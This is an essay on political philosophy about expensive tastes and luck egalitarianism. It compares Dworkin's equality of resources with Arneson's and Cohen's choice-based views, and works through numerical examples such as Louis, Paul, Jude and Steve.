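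Dworkin could reply that the auction is only a device for thinking about equality, and that an ideal auctioneer would have honest bidders and divisible goods. That is reasonable, but it limits what we can conclude from the auction about actual prices. People in real markets have unequal wealth, so the price of claret in a shop partly reflects the bids of the rich. If Louis has an ordinary income and wealthy collectors have bid up the price, he can fairly point out that he pays more than he would on Dworkin's island. Dworkin's argument does not entitle Louis to a subsidy, but it also does not show that the shop price is the true cost of his taste to others.

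Another difficulty is that more than one list of prices can clear the market. In an example from Pomona College, Bob and John share six baskets of eggs and six bottles of wine. On one list, Bob ends up with four baskets and one bottle, and John with two baskets and five bottles. On the other, Bob ends up with four baskets and two bottles, and John with two baskets and four bottles. We can work out the prices because the two men have equal budgets. On the first list, a basket must cost as much as two bottles, so each man's bundle is worth nine bottles. On the second, a basket must cost the same as one bottle, so each bundle is worth six.

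Neither man would swap bundles with the other under either list, so both lists pass the envy test. But Bob is better off with the second list and John with the first. Pomona College also notes that a person may prefer the bundle they would have had under the other list, and that the envy test compares bundles only within a list. The auctioneer therefore cannot use the test to choose between the lists.

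The possibility of more than one price list doesn't affect Louis's request, because he gets the same number of clamshells as everyone else on any list. (In the example of claret and beer, only one set of relative prices is possible, since each person spends everything on one drink.) But it weakens Dworkin's claim that a price measures what others give up. If a bottle of wine can be worth half a basket of eggs or a whole one, with the same people, tastes and goods, then what John takes from Bob by drinking it has no single correct value. Equality of resources gives a range of fair divisions, and luck determines where people end up within it.

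### Person, circumstances and insurance

Giving everyone the same number of clamshells would be unfair to a blind islander, who must spend some of them on help that others do not need. Dworkin wanted people's shares to reflect their ambitions but not their natural endowments. He therefore assigned tastes and ambitions to the person, and physical and mental powers to the person's circumstances. People pay for their tastes and ambitions out of an equal share, and society compensates them for poor circumstances.

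Dworkin used the idea of insurance to decide how much compensation people with disabilities should get. Suppose two people run the same risk of going blind and can buy insurance on the same terms. One buys it, the other does not, and both go blind. Their blindness is brute luck, but the difference in what they have afterwards is option luck, since either could have bought the policy. Nobody can buy insurance against having been born blind, so Dworkin asked how much cover the average person would buy if everyone faced the same risk. Society would collect the premiums as taxes and pay the benefit to everyone who is blind.

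Suppose 100 islanders have 60 clamshells each, and two of them are blind. If the average person would buy insurance against blindness that pays 30 clamshells, the two payments come to 60, and each islander owes a premium of 0.6. Each sighted islander then has 59.4 clamshells and each blind islander has 89.4. No official has to measure anyone's welfare, and the payment stays at 30 even if the blind would need more to be as well off as the rest.

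Blind people may still prefer a sighted neighbour's position after they have been compensated. In *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, Williams and Otsuka debate whether this matters. Otsuka argues that someone who takes the envy test seriously must remove envy over what people actually end up with, including their bodies. Where nothing can fully compensate for a severe disability, this would mean draining everyone else's resources, which he calls "mutually shared misery". Dworkin answered that people should be equally placed with respect to risk, not once they know how the risk turned out. Williams defends this as an account of what institutions should do about misfortunes they can affect. He accepts that a world with a cure may be more just in some other sense.

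Dworkin's insurance scheme avoids limitless transfers, but Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* raise the question of why people could imagine insuring against blindness but not against growing up with a taste they cannot afford. The notes answer that the imagined buyers know their ambitions but not their handicaps. Louis would already know about his taste for claret, and no insurer covers a loss that is certain to happen. But this means the scheme excludes expensive tastes only because Dworkin decided beforehand what the buyers would know, so it cannot also be a reason for treating tastes as part of the person.

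Cohen pressed this point with the example of gloomy people, who get less enjoyment than others out of the same life. Gloom does not seem to belong to the person, because it is not a belief about what makes a life good, but it isn't a lack of ability either. When Cohen raised the case with him, Dworkin suggested asking whether people would have insured against being gloomy. That question requires us to imagine that people don't know their own temperament, and if we can imagine that, we can presumably also imagine that they don't know their own tastes.

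Cohen had a more general objection to the line between person and circumstances. In the ordinary sense of "person", someone's intelligence is as much a part of them as their love of fishing. Dworkin separated the two because people form their ambitions with a sense of what these will cost others. But people also develop many of their abilities through practice, and they simply find themselves with many of their tastes. Cohen noticed that Dworkin did not consistently distinguish deciding what sort of life to pursue from deciding what sort of life to want. People do the first all the time but can seldom do the second. Cohen thought Dworkin's line looks plausible because readers wrongly assume that it separates what people choose from what they do not.

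### Cravings and Cohen's four objections

Dworkin made one exception to the rule that people pay for their own tastes. He treated an unwanted craving as a handicap, which the insurance scheme could cover, if it interfered with what the person wanted to do with their life and caused frustration or even pain when they could not satisfy it. His example was a person who craves music that is hard to obtain.

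Cohen pointed out that Dworkin's description of a craving has two parts, the wish to be rid of it and the frustration or pain it causes. Dworkin could not rely on the pain, because compensating people for pain means paying attention to their welfare, so he was left with the wish. On Cohen's reading, a taste counts as a handicap if and only if its holder disowns it instead of identifying with it. Cohen raised four objections to this test.

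One problem with the identification test is that some people never reflect on their cravings enough to disown them. An unreflective addict would get no help, even though a thoughtful person with the same addiction would. Dworkin could answer by asking what people would think of a craving if they did reflect on it. This would deal with most cases, but officials would have to guess at opinions that people haven't formed.

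Cohen also argued that people can suffer from a taste without wishing to lose it. In his example, Paul loves photography but cannot afford it, while Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul could afford to fish, but he cannot help hating it. He regrets that cameras cost so much, but he doesn't want to stop caring about photography. Cohen thought Paul could take responsibility for being the kind of person who loves photography and still reasonably deny responsibility for the cost.

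The next objection is that disowning a taste may matter only as a sign that the person did not choose it. Someone who still has a craving they want to be rid of presumably cannot help it. Cohen asked how we would feel about the music lover if he had cultivated his interest despite a wise teacher's warning that it would frustrate him. We would probably be less sympathetic, and Dworkin's test cannot explain why, since the craving is just as unwelcome. But the example shows only that choice also matters. Dworkin could make disowning a taste necessary but not sufficient for compensation, and deny it to people who had ignored a clear warning.

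Cohen's last case is a person who innocently acquired an expensive taste and now accepts a therapy that would remove it. The therapy is cheap to provide, and free and painless for the patient. Cohen thought that equality requires society to provide it, whether the patient feels pure relief at losing the taste or some regret. He inferred that a person's identification with a taste matters only as evidence about choice.

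This case seems weaker than the others. A patient who accepts the therapy has decided, on balance, to be without the taste, and Dworkin could treat that decision as disowning it. Paying for someone to lose a taste is also different from paying for them to indulge it. Society could offer Paul a therapy that made him enjoy fishing, and if he turned it down, Cohen and Dworkin would still disagree about the price of cameras.

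Paul's case is therefore the most damaging of the four. Dworkin can answer the others by adjusting the test, but Paul does identify with his taste and is worse off than Fred because of it, at least in enjoyment. Dworkin has to show that Paul has no claim despite this.

### Judging oneself worse off

Dworkin tried to show this in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000). He also argued there that views based on choice collapse into equality of welfare, but his main reply was that it does not matter whether people caused their own tastes. Clayton (2000) sets out the argument in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*. People ordinarily take responsibility for tastes that express their convictions about how to live. Dworkin thought it would be bizarre for someone to ask for compensation for the bad luck of finding Mozart more intriguing than hip-hop. But suppose a man cannot bear the taste of tap water, sees no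 good reason for this aversion and would rather be rid of it. In principle he may have a claim, because the aversion gets in the way of his life and is no part of what he thinks makes his life good.

Clayton turns this reply into an argument about what counts as a disadvantage. An unchosen taste may be a matter of brute luck, but it isn't necessarily bad luck. Someone might be delighted to be incapable of preferring beer to champagne. The comparative form of this idea, which Clayton calls the first person test and other philosophers call the continuity test, is that a person has a claim against someone else only if they judge themselves worse off overall by the standards they use in their own life.

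In Clayton's example, David and Michael are footballers who live in the same circumstances. Michael then acquires a taste for cricket, which is more expensive. His welfare drops, but he considers the new taste good luck and thinks his life is now more successful than David's. Suppose each has 60 units of resources, and Michael's new taste lowers his welfare from 60 to 40. Equality of welfare would give Michael 72 units and leave David with 48, so that each has a welfare of 48. David would give up 12 units to Michael, even though Michael believes he is already the better off of the two.

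The example is persuasive, and because Michael did not choose his taste, it works against Cohen as well as against equality of welfare. The continuity test also has a political argument in its favour. Any official list of advantages will include things that some citizens do not value, whereas the test lets each person judge by their own convictions who is worse off. Clayton connects this with Dworkin's hope that citizens could see themselves as joint authors of collective decisions. Michael could not honestly put his case to David in terms that he himself rejects when he thinks about his own life.

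The test also answers some of Cohen's complaints about equality of resources. People who feel the cold would generally prefer to have their neighbours' tolerance for it. Similarly, a man who suffers severe pain after moving his arms, a case Cohen used to show that egalitarians must care about welfare, would prefer to be free of that pain. Clayton notes that these people can meet the envy test's requirement for a complaint if that test covers anything they value, including freedom from pain. Reading the envy test this broadly helps Dworkin with the cases that made his view look harsh, but it brings equality of resources much closer to the view he was attacking.

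A person who values enjoyment for its own sake, and their tastes only as a means to it, may well envy someone whose tastes are cheaper. Clayton accepts that such people can claim compensation. One strange result is that a man who would happily give up photography for anything equally pleasant might get help, while Paul, who is devoted to it, would not.

Disability causes a more serious problem. A blind poet may think her life is more successful than those of her sighted neighbours. If she must judge herself worse off overall to have a claim, she cannot ask them for a guide dog. Yet, in May's account, Dworkin himself objected to equality of welfare partly because it would deny help to disabled people who have more welfare than others. He could avoid the problem by comparing people's circumstances one at a time, so that the poet need only prefer having sight to being blind. But he would then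 be giving up the overall judgment that ruled out Michael's claim.

Clayton's argument against Paul depends on describing carefully what Paul wants. If Paul said he wants welfare and has less of it than Fred, he would have a complaint by his own standards. Clayton replies that Paul wants welfare from photography, so he cannot honestly compare his life with Fred's by welfare alone. He also would not want to exchange his tastes for Fred's.

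Paul could refuse to exchange tastes with Fred and still think his own life is going worse than Fred's. Unlike Michael, who can play cricket and is pleased with how things have turned out, Paul cannot afford to take photographs. He may believe that photography is a finer pursuit than fishing and also that Fred, who spends every weekend doing what he loves, has a more successful life than a photographer without a camera. If so, he judges himself worse off overall by his own standards, and he passes the continuity test without disowning anything. To refuse him compensation, Dworkin would have to return to the auction and argue that the price of cameras is one of the background facts that determine Paul's fair share.

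## Arneson and Cohen on choice and luck

Cohen would subsidize Paul's photography because Paul did not choose to love an expensive hobby or to hate a cheap one. On this view, people with low welfare have a claim on others unless their own choices explain it. Arneson and Cohen each published a version of the idea in 1989. Cohen had formed his criticisms of Dworkin before he knew of Arneson's similar ones, but reading Arneson showed him the positive view they implied.

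Cohen explained why choice should make this difference by comparing two people who both need twice the usual resources to be as well off as others. One shops at Fortnum's, an expensive London store, because he can't be bothered to walk to the street market. The other has kidney failure and needs the extra money for dialysis. Cohen thought that making everyone else pay for the shopper's easily avoidable waste would exploit them, and that egalitarians should object to exploitation as well as to bad luck. Paying for dialysis may also lower other people's welfare, but he did not count this as an egalitarian objection, because keeping total welfare high by refusing to pay for dialysis does not increase equality.

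### Equal opportunity for welfare

Arneson defined an opportunity as a chance of getting a good if one seeks it. To compare people's opportunities for welfare, he imagined drawing a decision tree for each person at the start of adulthood. The tree contains every choice open to them, the possible outcomes of each choice with their probabilities, the choices that would follow, and so on to the end of life. Each path through the choices has an expected welfare, which is the sum of each possible outcome's welfare multiplied by its probability. Two trees are equivalent if their best paths have equal expected welfare, their second-best paths have equal expected welfare, and so on.

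People with equivalent decision trees may still differ in how well they know their options, how sensibly they choose and how much willpower they have. Arneson therefore required options to be "effectively equivalent", which can happen in three ways. People may have equivalent trees and be equally good at using them. Those who are worse at using them may have trees that are better by just enough to make up for it. Or people may have equivalent trees and be responsible themselves for any differences in how well they use them. Opportunities need to be equal only at some point in life, as long as any later inequality results from people's voluntary choices or negligence.

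Suppose Ann, Ben and Dora share 180 units of resources at the start of adulthood. Ann and Ben get 1 unit of welfare from each unit of resources. Dora gets half a unit because of an expensive taste she did nothing to acquire. All three can take a free course in fine wine. The course has an even chance of giving whoever takes it a taste that halves their welfare from each unit, and otherwise has no effect. The table compares their options under equal shares and under shares that equalize opportunity.

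| Person and share | Welfare without the course | Welfare if they take it and acquire the taste | Welfare if they take it and do not | Expected welfare of taking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann or Ben, 60 units | 60 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Dora, 60 units | 30 | 15 | 30 | 22.5 |
| Ann or Ben, 45 units | 45 | 22.5 | 45 | 33.75 |
| Dora, 90 units | 45 | 22.5 | 45 | 33.75 |

With equal shares, Dora has worse options than Ann and Ben, whatever she does. Once she has 90 units and they have 45 each, all three decision trees are equivalent. Ann then takes the course and acquires the taste, so her welfare drops to 22.5. Equality of welfare would require taking 9 units from Ben and 18 from Dora and giving them to Ann, leaving everyone with a welfare of 36. Equal opportunity for welfare would leave the shares unchanged, because Ann could have skipped the course and had a welfare of 45 like the others. Ann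 and Dora now get the same welfare from each unit, but Dora has twice as many units.

The example assumes that Ann's new taste is no wiser than her old one. Arneson counted only well-considered preferences, so a taste that Ann adopted after reflecting well might count for more than the one it replaced. He made this point about someone who converts from Buddhism to Hinduism and is right to think the new religion better founded. The convert's welfare has not necessarily fallen, even if the new religion's aims are harder to achieve.

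Even a taste for one's own liberty can be expensive and unchosen. Arneson considered a scheme in which everyone owns an equal share of everyone else's working time. A talented person's time is more valuable, so she must pay far more than an untalented person to buy back her freedom. Dworkin called this "the slavery of the talented". Her desire for liberty is therefore an expensive taste, although the untalented person wants liberty too. Arneson thought that people plainly do not choose whether to care about their own liberty, so equal opportunity for welfare would compensate her.

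### Equal prospects and unequal luck

Arneson wrote in 1989 that when people have equal opportunities for welfare, any inequality in how they end up is due to things within their control. In a 1995 postscript he called this "obviously false". Lightning may strike Smith and miss Jones, standing next to him, although the two had the same prospects and chose equally well. Arneson also borrowed an example from the political philosopher Brian Barry, in which nurses secretly switch newborn babies at random between rich and poor families. Every baby has the same prospects at birth, but Arneson still thought such a society would be far from just.

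Arneson therefore distinguished two versions of his principle. "True" equal opportunity requires that people have the same expected welfare if they behave as prudently as anyone could reasonably expect, given their abilities. It can justify guardrails at cliff edges and compulsory saving for old age, which mainly help people who are careless or short-sighted. "Strict" equal opportunity requires that people who behave this prudently all end up with the same welfare. Unlike the strict version, the true version allows inequalities caused by lightning, or by a pest that makes one person's favourite drink expensive, if everyone's drink was equally at risk.

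Arneson doubted the strict version because it condemns the result of a high-stakes game between two people who start with the same prospects and both agree to play. Knight, in *An Argument for All-Luck Egalitarianism*, thinks egalitarians should condemn it, because they should neutralize option luck as well as brute luck. Suppose Ben takes the wine course too but does not acquire the taste, so he still has a welfare of 45 while Ann's is 22.5. They made the same choice, so only luck explains the difference. If they pooled their 90 units to cancel that luck, Ann would get 60 and Ben 30, for a welfare of 30 each. On Knight's view, Ann would then have a claim against Ben, who took the same risk, but this reasoning gives her none against Dora, who declined it.

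### Equal access to advantage

Cohen thought that equal opportunity for welfare improved on equality of welfare but was not quite right. He thought egalitarians should try to eliminate involuntary disadvantage, meaning any disadvantage that does not appropriately reflect choices a person has made, is making or would make. He called this equal access to advantage. "Advantage" includes welfare, but also resources and physical abilities, whether or not they increase a person's welfare. He preferred "access" to "opportunity" because people who are weak or slow-witted may have the same opportunities as others but be unable to use them. Arneson had already allowed for such differences in ability, so the two mainly disagree about what counts as an advantage.

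Cohen argued for counting both resources and welfare with the example of a man whose legs are paralysed and who needs an expensive wheelchair. Egalitarians would want him to have one without first asking how unhappy he was. They would not refuse a wheelchair to Tiny Tim, the disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, on the grounds that his cheerful temperament makes up for his disability. Cohen concluded that people can have a claim to resources that does not depend on their welfare or their opportunities for it.

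The man can also move his arms, better than most people can, but he suffers severe pain in them afterwards. An expensive medicine would prevent the pain. Cohen distinguished between what is difficult and what is costly. Cohen would find it extremely difficult to carry someone to Heathrow on the back of his bicycle, but it would cost him nothing, since he would enjoy the challenge. For the man with painful arms, moving them is easy but costly. The medicine doesn't give him an ability he lacks, unless we count avoiding pain as an ability, and Cohen thought that anyone who did so would be concerned with welfare under another name.

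The pain is a problem for Dworkin unless he reads the envy test broadly, and the paralysed legs are a problem for Arneson. Arneson took welfare to be the satisfaction of preferences, and a cheerful boy may still strongly prefer to walk. The problem would be more serious if welfare meant enjoyment, since Tiny Tim has plenty of that. On Arneson's definition, Cohen would have to add that the rest of Tim's life goes so well that his preferences are as fully satisfied overall as other people's. Arneson replied in his postscript that his notion of welfare does not depend on a person's actual beliefs and desires, so Tim might be badly off without thinking so. This could justify the wheelchair, but it fits poorly with his earlier criticism of the economist Amartya Sen, in which he doubted that an ability could be valuable to someone who, after full reflection, placed no value on it.

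### Where Cohen and Dworkin part

Cohen and Dworkin both refuse to compensate Louis, but their different reasons lead them to different conclusions about Paul. Under Dworkin's envy test, there is no inequality between Paul and Fred, since Paul could afford to fish. Cohen thinks Paul should get help, for example through subsidized community leisure facilities, and accepts that this means relying less on market prices.

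Cohen also accused Dworkin of treating work and leisure inconsistently. In one of Dworkin's examples, Adrian can earn a living doing something he enjoys because other people want to buy what he produces. Claude cannot, because there is no demand for what he would enjoy producing. Dworkin thought this gave Claude a claim to redress, apart from any difference in their incomes. Suppose that Adrian's hobby is fishing and Claude's is photography, and that fishing tackle is cheap because enough people buy it for manufacturers to mass-produce it. Other people's preferences again make a satisfying life available to Adrian and not to Claude. Cohen thought it absurd to compensate Claude for his work and not for his leisure.

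Dworkin could avoid the inconsistency by no longer counting satisfying work as a resource, and Michael Otsuka thought he should never have counted it as one. Cohen replied that Dworkin needs this classification for his argument against auctioning people's labour. That argument assumes that talented people who had to buy back their own time would envy the combination of work and income that others enjoy. If satisfying work is not a resource, their envy no longer shows that the shares are unequal. Cohen seems to be right that Dworkin cannot consistently accept Claude's claim about work and reject Paul's, but Dworkin could reject both, so consistency alone doesn't establish Paul's claim.

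### Jude and the bullfights

Dworkin invented another character, Jude, to cast doubt on the importance of choice. Jude begins with very modest desires. After reading Hemingway, he cultivates a taste for watching bullfights. He now needs more money than before to reach an average level of welfare, though still less than other people. Cohen called such tastes "cheap expensive tastes".

Suppose everyone else has 60 units of resources and 60 units of welfare, and there are so many people that Jude's share hardly affects theirs. At first, Jude gets 3 units of welfare from each unit of resources, so he needs only 20 units of resources to be as well off as the rest. After he takes up bullfighting, he gets only 1.5 units of welfare from each, so he needs 40.

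| View | Jude's resources | His welfare with the new taste |
|---|---|---|
| Equality of welfare | 40 | 60 |
| Equal opportunity for welfare | 20 | 30 |
| Equality of resources | 60 | 90 |
| Equal access to advantage, as Cohen applied it | At least 40, but less than 60 | At least 60, but less than 90 |

Under equal opportunity for welfare, Jude gets only 20 units because that would have been enough if he had kept his original tastes, and Cohen thought he could have resisted the new one without great hardship. Jude ends up with a third of other people's resources and half their welfare. On Dworkin's view, Jude's tastes don't matter and he gets the same 60 units as everyone else. Cohen rejected both results. He saw no obvious injustice in Jude's getting enough money to travel to Spain, since Jude would still have fewer resources than others and the same welfare. But he also thought it reasonable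 to ask Jude to accept somewhat less than a normal share because Jude turns resources into welfare so efficiently.

This seems the most sensible treatment of Jude, but Cohen disliked having to combine resources and welfare to reach it. He hoped someone would find a more fundamental measure that explained why both matter. Until then, he suggested, his view was perhaps only a "semitheory".

A simple calculation gives some support to his unease. Cohen did not propose a rate for trading resources against welfare. Let advantage be a weighted average of the two, with weight s on resources and 1 − s on welfare, so that everyone else has an advantage of 60. If Jude is responsible for giving up his original tastes, his share R should equalize the advantage he could have had with them:

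sR + 3(1 − s)R = 60, which gives R = 60/(3 − 2s).

Jude gets 20 units if only welfare counts (s = 0), as under equal opportunity for welfare, and 60 if only resources count (s = 1), as under equality of resources. With equal weights he gets 30, which is too few to give a lover of bullfights ordinary welfare. He gets at least 40 only if resources count at least three times as much as welfare. So either Cohen gave resources a very large weight, or he did not hold Jude fully responsible for a choice that Jude plainly made.

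### Tastes a person could lose, and burdens a person wants

Cohen held that society has a duty to pay for therapy that removes an unchosen expensive taste only if the therapy costs no more than compensating the person for keeping the taste. If a therapy costing 15 units let Dora get as much welfare from each unit of resources as Ann and Ben do, the remaining 165 units would give each of them a welfare of 55, whereas compensating Dora for her taste leaves each with 45. The therapy would be worth buying at any price below 45 units. Arneson similarly thought that compensation for unchosen preferences could stop once people could reach the same welfare as others by adapting.

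Neither rule deals well with people who refuse to change because they believe in what they value. Scanlon gave the example of a religion that makes its followers feel guilty. He found it odd to compensate them for this guilt as if it were bad luck, since they think they ought to feel it. Cohen could not answer that they had chosen the religion, because most people acquire their religion through their upbringing, much as they acquire a language. He considered compensating them anyway, perhaps by giving them priority for scarce recreational facilities, because other people may reasonably think their guilt is a mistake. In the end he amended his principle to require compensation for disadvantages that people did not choose and "would choose not to suffer from".

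The amendment excludes the guilty believer, but not someone who loves Alban Berg's music and cannot afford to hear it. The believer's guilt is part of their faith, whereas nobody thinks Berg's music is better than be-bop because it costs more. Cohen thought it might even be right to provide a concert hall for people who had refused an offer to train them out of their taste. ArtsJournal's column *Equality the arts and the problem of expensive tastes* (2026) similarly expresses little moral concern for people who want things only because they are expensive, but more for those who value something for its own sake that happens to be expensive.

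Cohen said the amendment had negligible consequences for policy, but it weakens one of his criticisms of Dworkin. He had suggested that a person's attitude to a taste matters only as evidence of whether they chose it. But the believer did not choose the guilt, and lacks a claim because of their attitude to it. Cohen can still say that Paul's case is different, since Paul embraces photography but not its price.

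### Free will and degrees of choice

Arneson's equal opportunity for welfare depends on choice, and he accepted that it is no different from equality of welfare if hard determinism is true. Hard determinism is the view that earlier causes fix everything people do, so nobody is responsible for any of it. Ann would then be no more responsible for taking the wine course than Dora is for her childhood taste, and each of the three would again have a claim to a welfare of 36.

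Cohen agreed that political philosophers might be "up to our necks in the free will problem", but he did not think this was a reason to abandon the theory. He argued that egalitarians do not need to sort every action into chosen and unchosen, because choices can be more or less genuine. Someone who knew a great deal about the likely cost of a taste has less cause for complaint than someone who knew little, and nobody has to say exactly how much knowledge is enough. In his view, people should get help to the extent that their disadvantage does not reflect genuine choice.

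Suppose that Ann and Ben share 120 units equally, and that Ann has a welfare of 30 because of a taste she cultivated, while Ben has a welfare of 60. If choice explains half of this gap, half of it should remain. Moving 10 units from Ben to Ann achieves this, since it leaves her with a welfare of 35 and him with 50. If choice explains 80 per cent of the gap, a gap of 24 should remain, which requires moving only 4 units.

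Cohen also held that no part of anyone's situation is wholly due to genuine choice, so even Louis should apparently get some compensation. Cohen's flat refusal can therefore be only an approximation, though perhaps a close one if Louis was well informed. The larger problem is finding the percentages. They depend on more than how much Ann knew, and Cohen did not explain how to combine her knowledge with the other factors.

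Arneson conceded that real governments would be "staggeringly ignorant" of the facts they needed to compare people's opportunities, and that few people would trust them to collect such facts. He thought governments might have to use resources as a rough substitute for welfare, so his view and Dworkin's might differ little in practice. He thought this did not affect which view was correct as an ideal. That answer is not available to those who take a "fact-sensitive" approach, on which principles of justice depend partly on facts. *Pluralist welfare egalitarianism and the expensive tastes objection* (2016) argues that Cohen's appeal to responsibility fails to answer the objection from expensive tastes for theories of this kind.

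The article explores a different defence of equality of welfare, which gives weight to efficiency as well as equality. Efficiency gives a reason to limit transfers to Ann regardless of her choices, because each unit that Ben gives up lowers his welfare by 1 unit and raises hers by only half a unit. But efficiency would limit transfers to blind people in the same way, so it cannot explain why they have a stronger claim than Louis.

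### Does the view become equality of welfare again?

Dworkin argued in *Sovereign Virtue* that appeals to choice fail even if people sometimes choose freely. As Clayton explains, Dworkin separated causal responsibility, which concerns what brought about a person's situation, from consequential responsibility, which concerns who should bear its costs. Cohen made the second depend on the first, so Louis must pay for his taste because he caused himself to have it. Dworkin replied that Louis must have cultivated the taste because of a deeper conviction about what was worth wanting, which he did not choose. If he did choose that conviction, he had a reason, and we can ask where that reason came from until we reach something he did not choose. So nobody is causally responsible for everything that led to their tastes. On Cohen's view, nobody would then have to bear the cost of their tastes, and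 equal access to welfare would become equality of welfare.

The philosopher Nils Holtug replied in 2015 that Dworkin had not shown that the view collapses in this way, or that it relies on a faulty account of luck. Dworkin's argument seems to go wrong in assuming that people are responsible for a choice only if they are also responsible for everything that led them to make it. Neither Arneson nor Cohen needs this assumption. In the decision tree, Ann's options matter. Her unchosen curiosity about wine explains why she took the course, but she could still have skipped it. Cohen likewise thought Jude responsible because he could easily have resisted the desire to cultivate his taste, not because he had chosen that desire.

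The assumption would also rule out responsibility for much more than tastes. People who gamble usually do so because they enjoy risk or want money, and they rarely chose to be like that. If this made them blameless for the result, society would have to cover their losses, which Dworkin did not want. He can avoid this consequence because he held people responsible for their choices because they endorse the convictions behind them, not because they caused those convictions. But then his objection works only against an unusually demanding theory of choice, which Cohen and Arneson had no reason to accept.

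Dworkin's argument raises a problem for the idea that choice comes in degrees. Suppose Louis was brought up to believe that appreciating fine food is one of the highest human achievements, while Ann took her wine course on a whim. Both could have chosen not to cultivate their tastes, but Louis would have had to act against one of his deepest convictions. If this makes his choice less genuine than Ann's, he has a stronger claim to a subsidy, even though he is more devoted to his expensive taste and less willing to give it up. Cohen later accepted that some chosen tastes deserve compensation, a position that Knight (2009) thinks either depends on morally arbitrary distinctions or comes close to equality of welfare.

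## Responsibility for a taste and responsibility for its cost

Cohen accepted this in *Expensive Taste Rides Again* (2004), where he corrected two sentences of his 1989 article. He first clarified that people must be responsible for the expense of a taste, not just for having it. Under the second sentence, people had to pay for any taste they could have avoided or could now unlearn. He now exempted tastes that express a judgment about what is valuable, even if people cultivated them deliberately. Knight regards the first change as a necessary clarification and the second as a mistake, though one that points to a real problem.

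### Preference luck and price luck

Dworkin, replying to Cohen in the same volume, names two kinds of luck. People have bad preference luck if they are unlucky to have the preferences they do, given what those preferences cost, and bad price luck if they are unlucky that their preferences cost so much. Anyone with an expensive taste can describe their trouble either way. The difference matters when someone is responsible for the preference but not for the price.

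Steve, the steak lover, can get at most 10 units of welfare from his £10 by buying one steak, while Harry can get 50 by buying five hamburgers. Knight then supposes that Steve once had Harry's taste and deliberately changed it, perhaps when steak cost only £2. The table compares two tests. Under the taste test, Steve has a claim if he is not responsible for loving steak, and under the cost test, he has one if he is not responsible for the expense of loving it.

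| How Steve came to love steak | Price of steak then | Most welfare he could get from £10 then | Taste test | Cost test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He grew up with the taste | £10 | 10 | Claim | Claim |
| He cultivated it | £10 | 10 | No claim | No claim |
| He cultivated it, and nobody could foresee a rise in price | £2 | 50 | No claim | Claim |
| He cultivated it, knowing that a rise was likely | £2 | 50 | No claim | No claim |

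The third row shows why Cohen preferred the cost test. When steak cost £2, five steaks gave Steve 50 units, as many as five hamburgers had given him before. Changing his taste left him no worse off, and his whole loss came from a later price rise he could not have expected. In the fourth row, he knowingly took the risk that the price would rise, and it did.

If Steve has a full claim, and both foods come in portions of any size, equal welfare requires Harry to give him about £6.67, which leaves each man with a welfare of about 16.7. Harry loses 33 units so that Steve can gain fewer than 7, and Harry did nothing to make steak expensive. Cohen could answer that Harry did nothing to make hamburgers cheap either, and that if the prices had moved the other way, Harry would have the claim. Compensating people for price luck makes them share the risk that whatever they love will become expensive.

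It is less clear that people would want to share this risk. Dworkin's insurance test depends on what cover people would have bought. Steve cannot insure against a taste he already has, but he could insure against a future price rise. Suppose steak costs £2 and has an even chance of rising to £10. A fair policy takes £2 from Steve if the price stays low and pays him £2 if it rises. Without the policy he gets 50 units or 10, an average of 30. With it he gets 40 or 12, an average of 26. His average falls because the policy pays him when money buys the least steak. He would buy it only if he cared much more about avoiding the worst outcome than about the average, so the insurance test supports smaller transfers for price luck than Cohen's view does, and perhaps none.

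Dworkin rejected the claim for a more basic reason. He thought Cohen's argument presupposes that welfare can measure equality, Dye reports in *Dworkin and His Critics*, a review of the book that contains both essays. For Dworkin, the prices set by a fair auction determine what an equal share is. Steve has his £10, and he seems unlucky only when someone compares his welfare with Harry's.

Dworkin is right about what Cohen presupposes, but Cohen had argued for that presupposition separately, using the example of the man who can move his arms easily but suffers pain afterwards. Readers who would buy that man his medicine already think welfare matters to equality. They might still distinguish between relieving pain and supplying steak, so the arm case does not settle Steve's.

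### Judgmental and brute tastes

Cohen's second change depends on a distinction between judgmental tastes, which rest on a judgment that their object is valuable, and brute tastes, which do not. His example of a brute taste was his own liking for Diet Coke, a drink he did not particularly approve of. People who love Berg's music, by contrast, usually think it is good music.

In 2004 Cohen held that people who cultivate a judgmental taste may deserve compensation even if they could have avoided developing it. He argued that others cannot reasonably expect them not to have developed the taste, or to get rid of it now, because they identify with it. To expect them to go without what they value is to ask them to accept "an alienation from what is deep in them".

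Cohen therefore treated endorsement, which was Dworkin's reason for refusing compensation, as a reason for offering it.

The new position makes it hard to keep refusing Louis compensation. Dworkin had described him as trying to make his life better, so his taste for claret and plovers' eggs presumably rests on a judgment of value. Knight points out that Dworkin had already considered this in 1981 and thought it made Louis's request, if anything, less appealing than that of someone who tries an expensive experience on a whim and gets hooked. Cohen's distinction makes Louis's request the stronger of the two, because he would have had to act against his convictions to avoid his taste, while the other person would have missed only a moment's pleasure.

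Dworkin and Cohen also differ over when endorsement matters. Dworkin asks whether people now wish to be rid of a taste. On Knight's reading, Cohen must ask whether they valued its object before they acquired it, because only an earlier judgment could have made it unreasonable to expect them not to acquire the taste. The next table assumes that Steve acquired his taste by choice, knew that steak cost £10, and cannot change now.

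| Did Steve value steak beforehand? | His attitude to the taste now | Dworkin | Cohen in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Glad to have it | No claim | Claim |
| Yes | Wishes it gone | Possible claim | Claim |
| No | Glad to have it | No claim | No claim |
| No | Wishes it gone | Possible claim | No claim |

In the third row, Steve came to value steak only after acquiring the taste. His devotion to steak may explain why he would refuse to give up the taste, but it cannot excuse a choice he made before he felt that devotion.

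Cohen's argument from alienation works better against making people give up a taste than against making them pay for it. Someone who can afford to hear Berg only twice a year still has the taste and the judgment behind it, so they are not alienated from their love of the music. Cohen thought it unreasonable to expect people even to limit how far they satisfy a preference they identify with, but nearly everyone has to do this with some of their preferences, including people whose tastes are cheap. The Berg lover could object to having to do it more than others, but that is a complaint about unequal welfare, which someone with a brute taste could make just as well.

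### Burdens that belong to a commitment

Some burdens of a valued commitment are not bad luck for the person who bears them. Cohen said that Scanlon's guilty believer suffers neither from choice nor from bad luck, because the guilt is intrinsic to his religion. Other burdens only accompany a commitment, and a person could be rid of them without giving up any of their beliefs. Cohen saw nothing strange in a poor or lame believer asking for the cost of transport to a pilgrimage that their religion requires.

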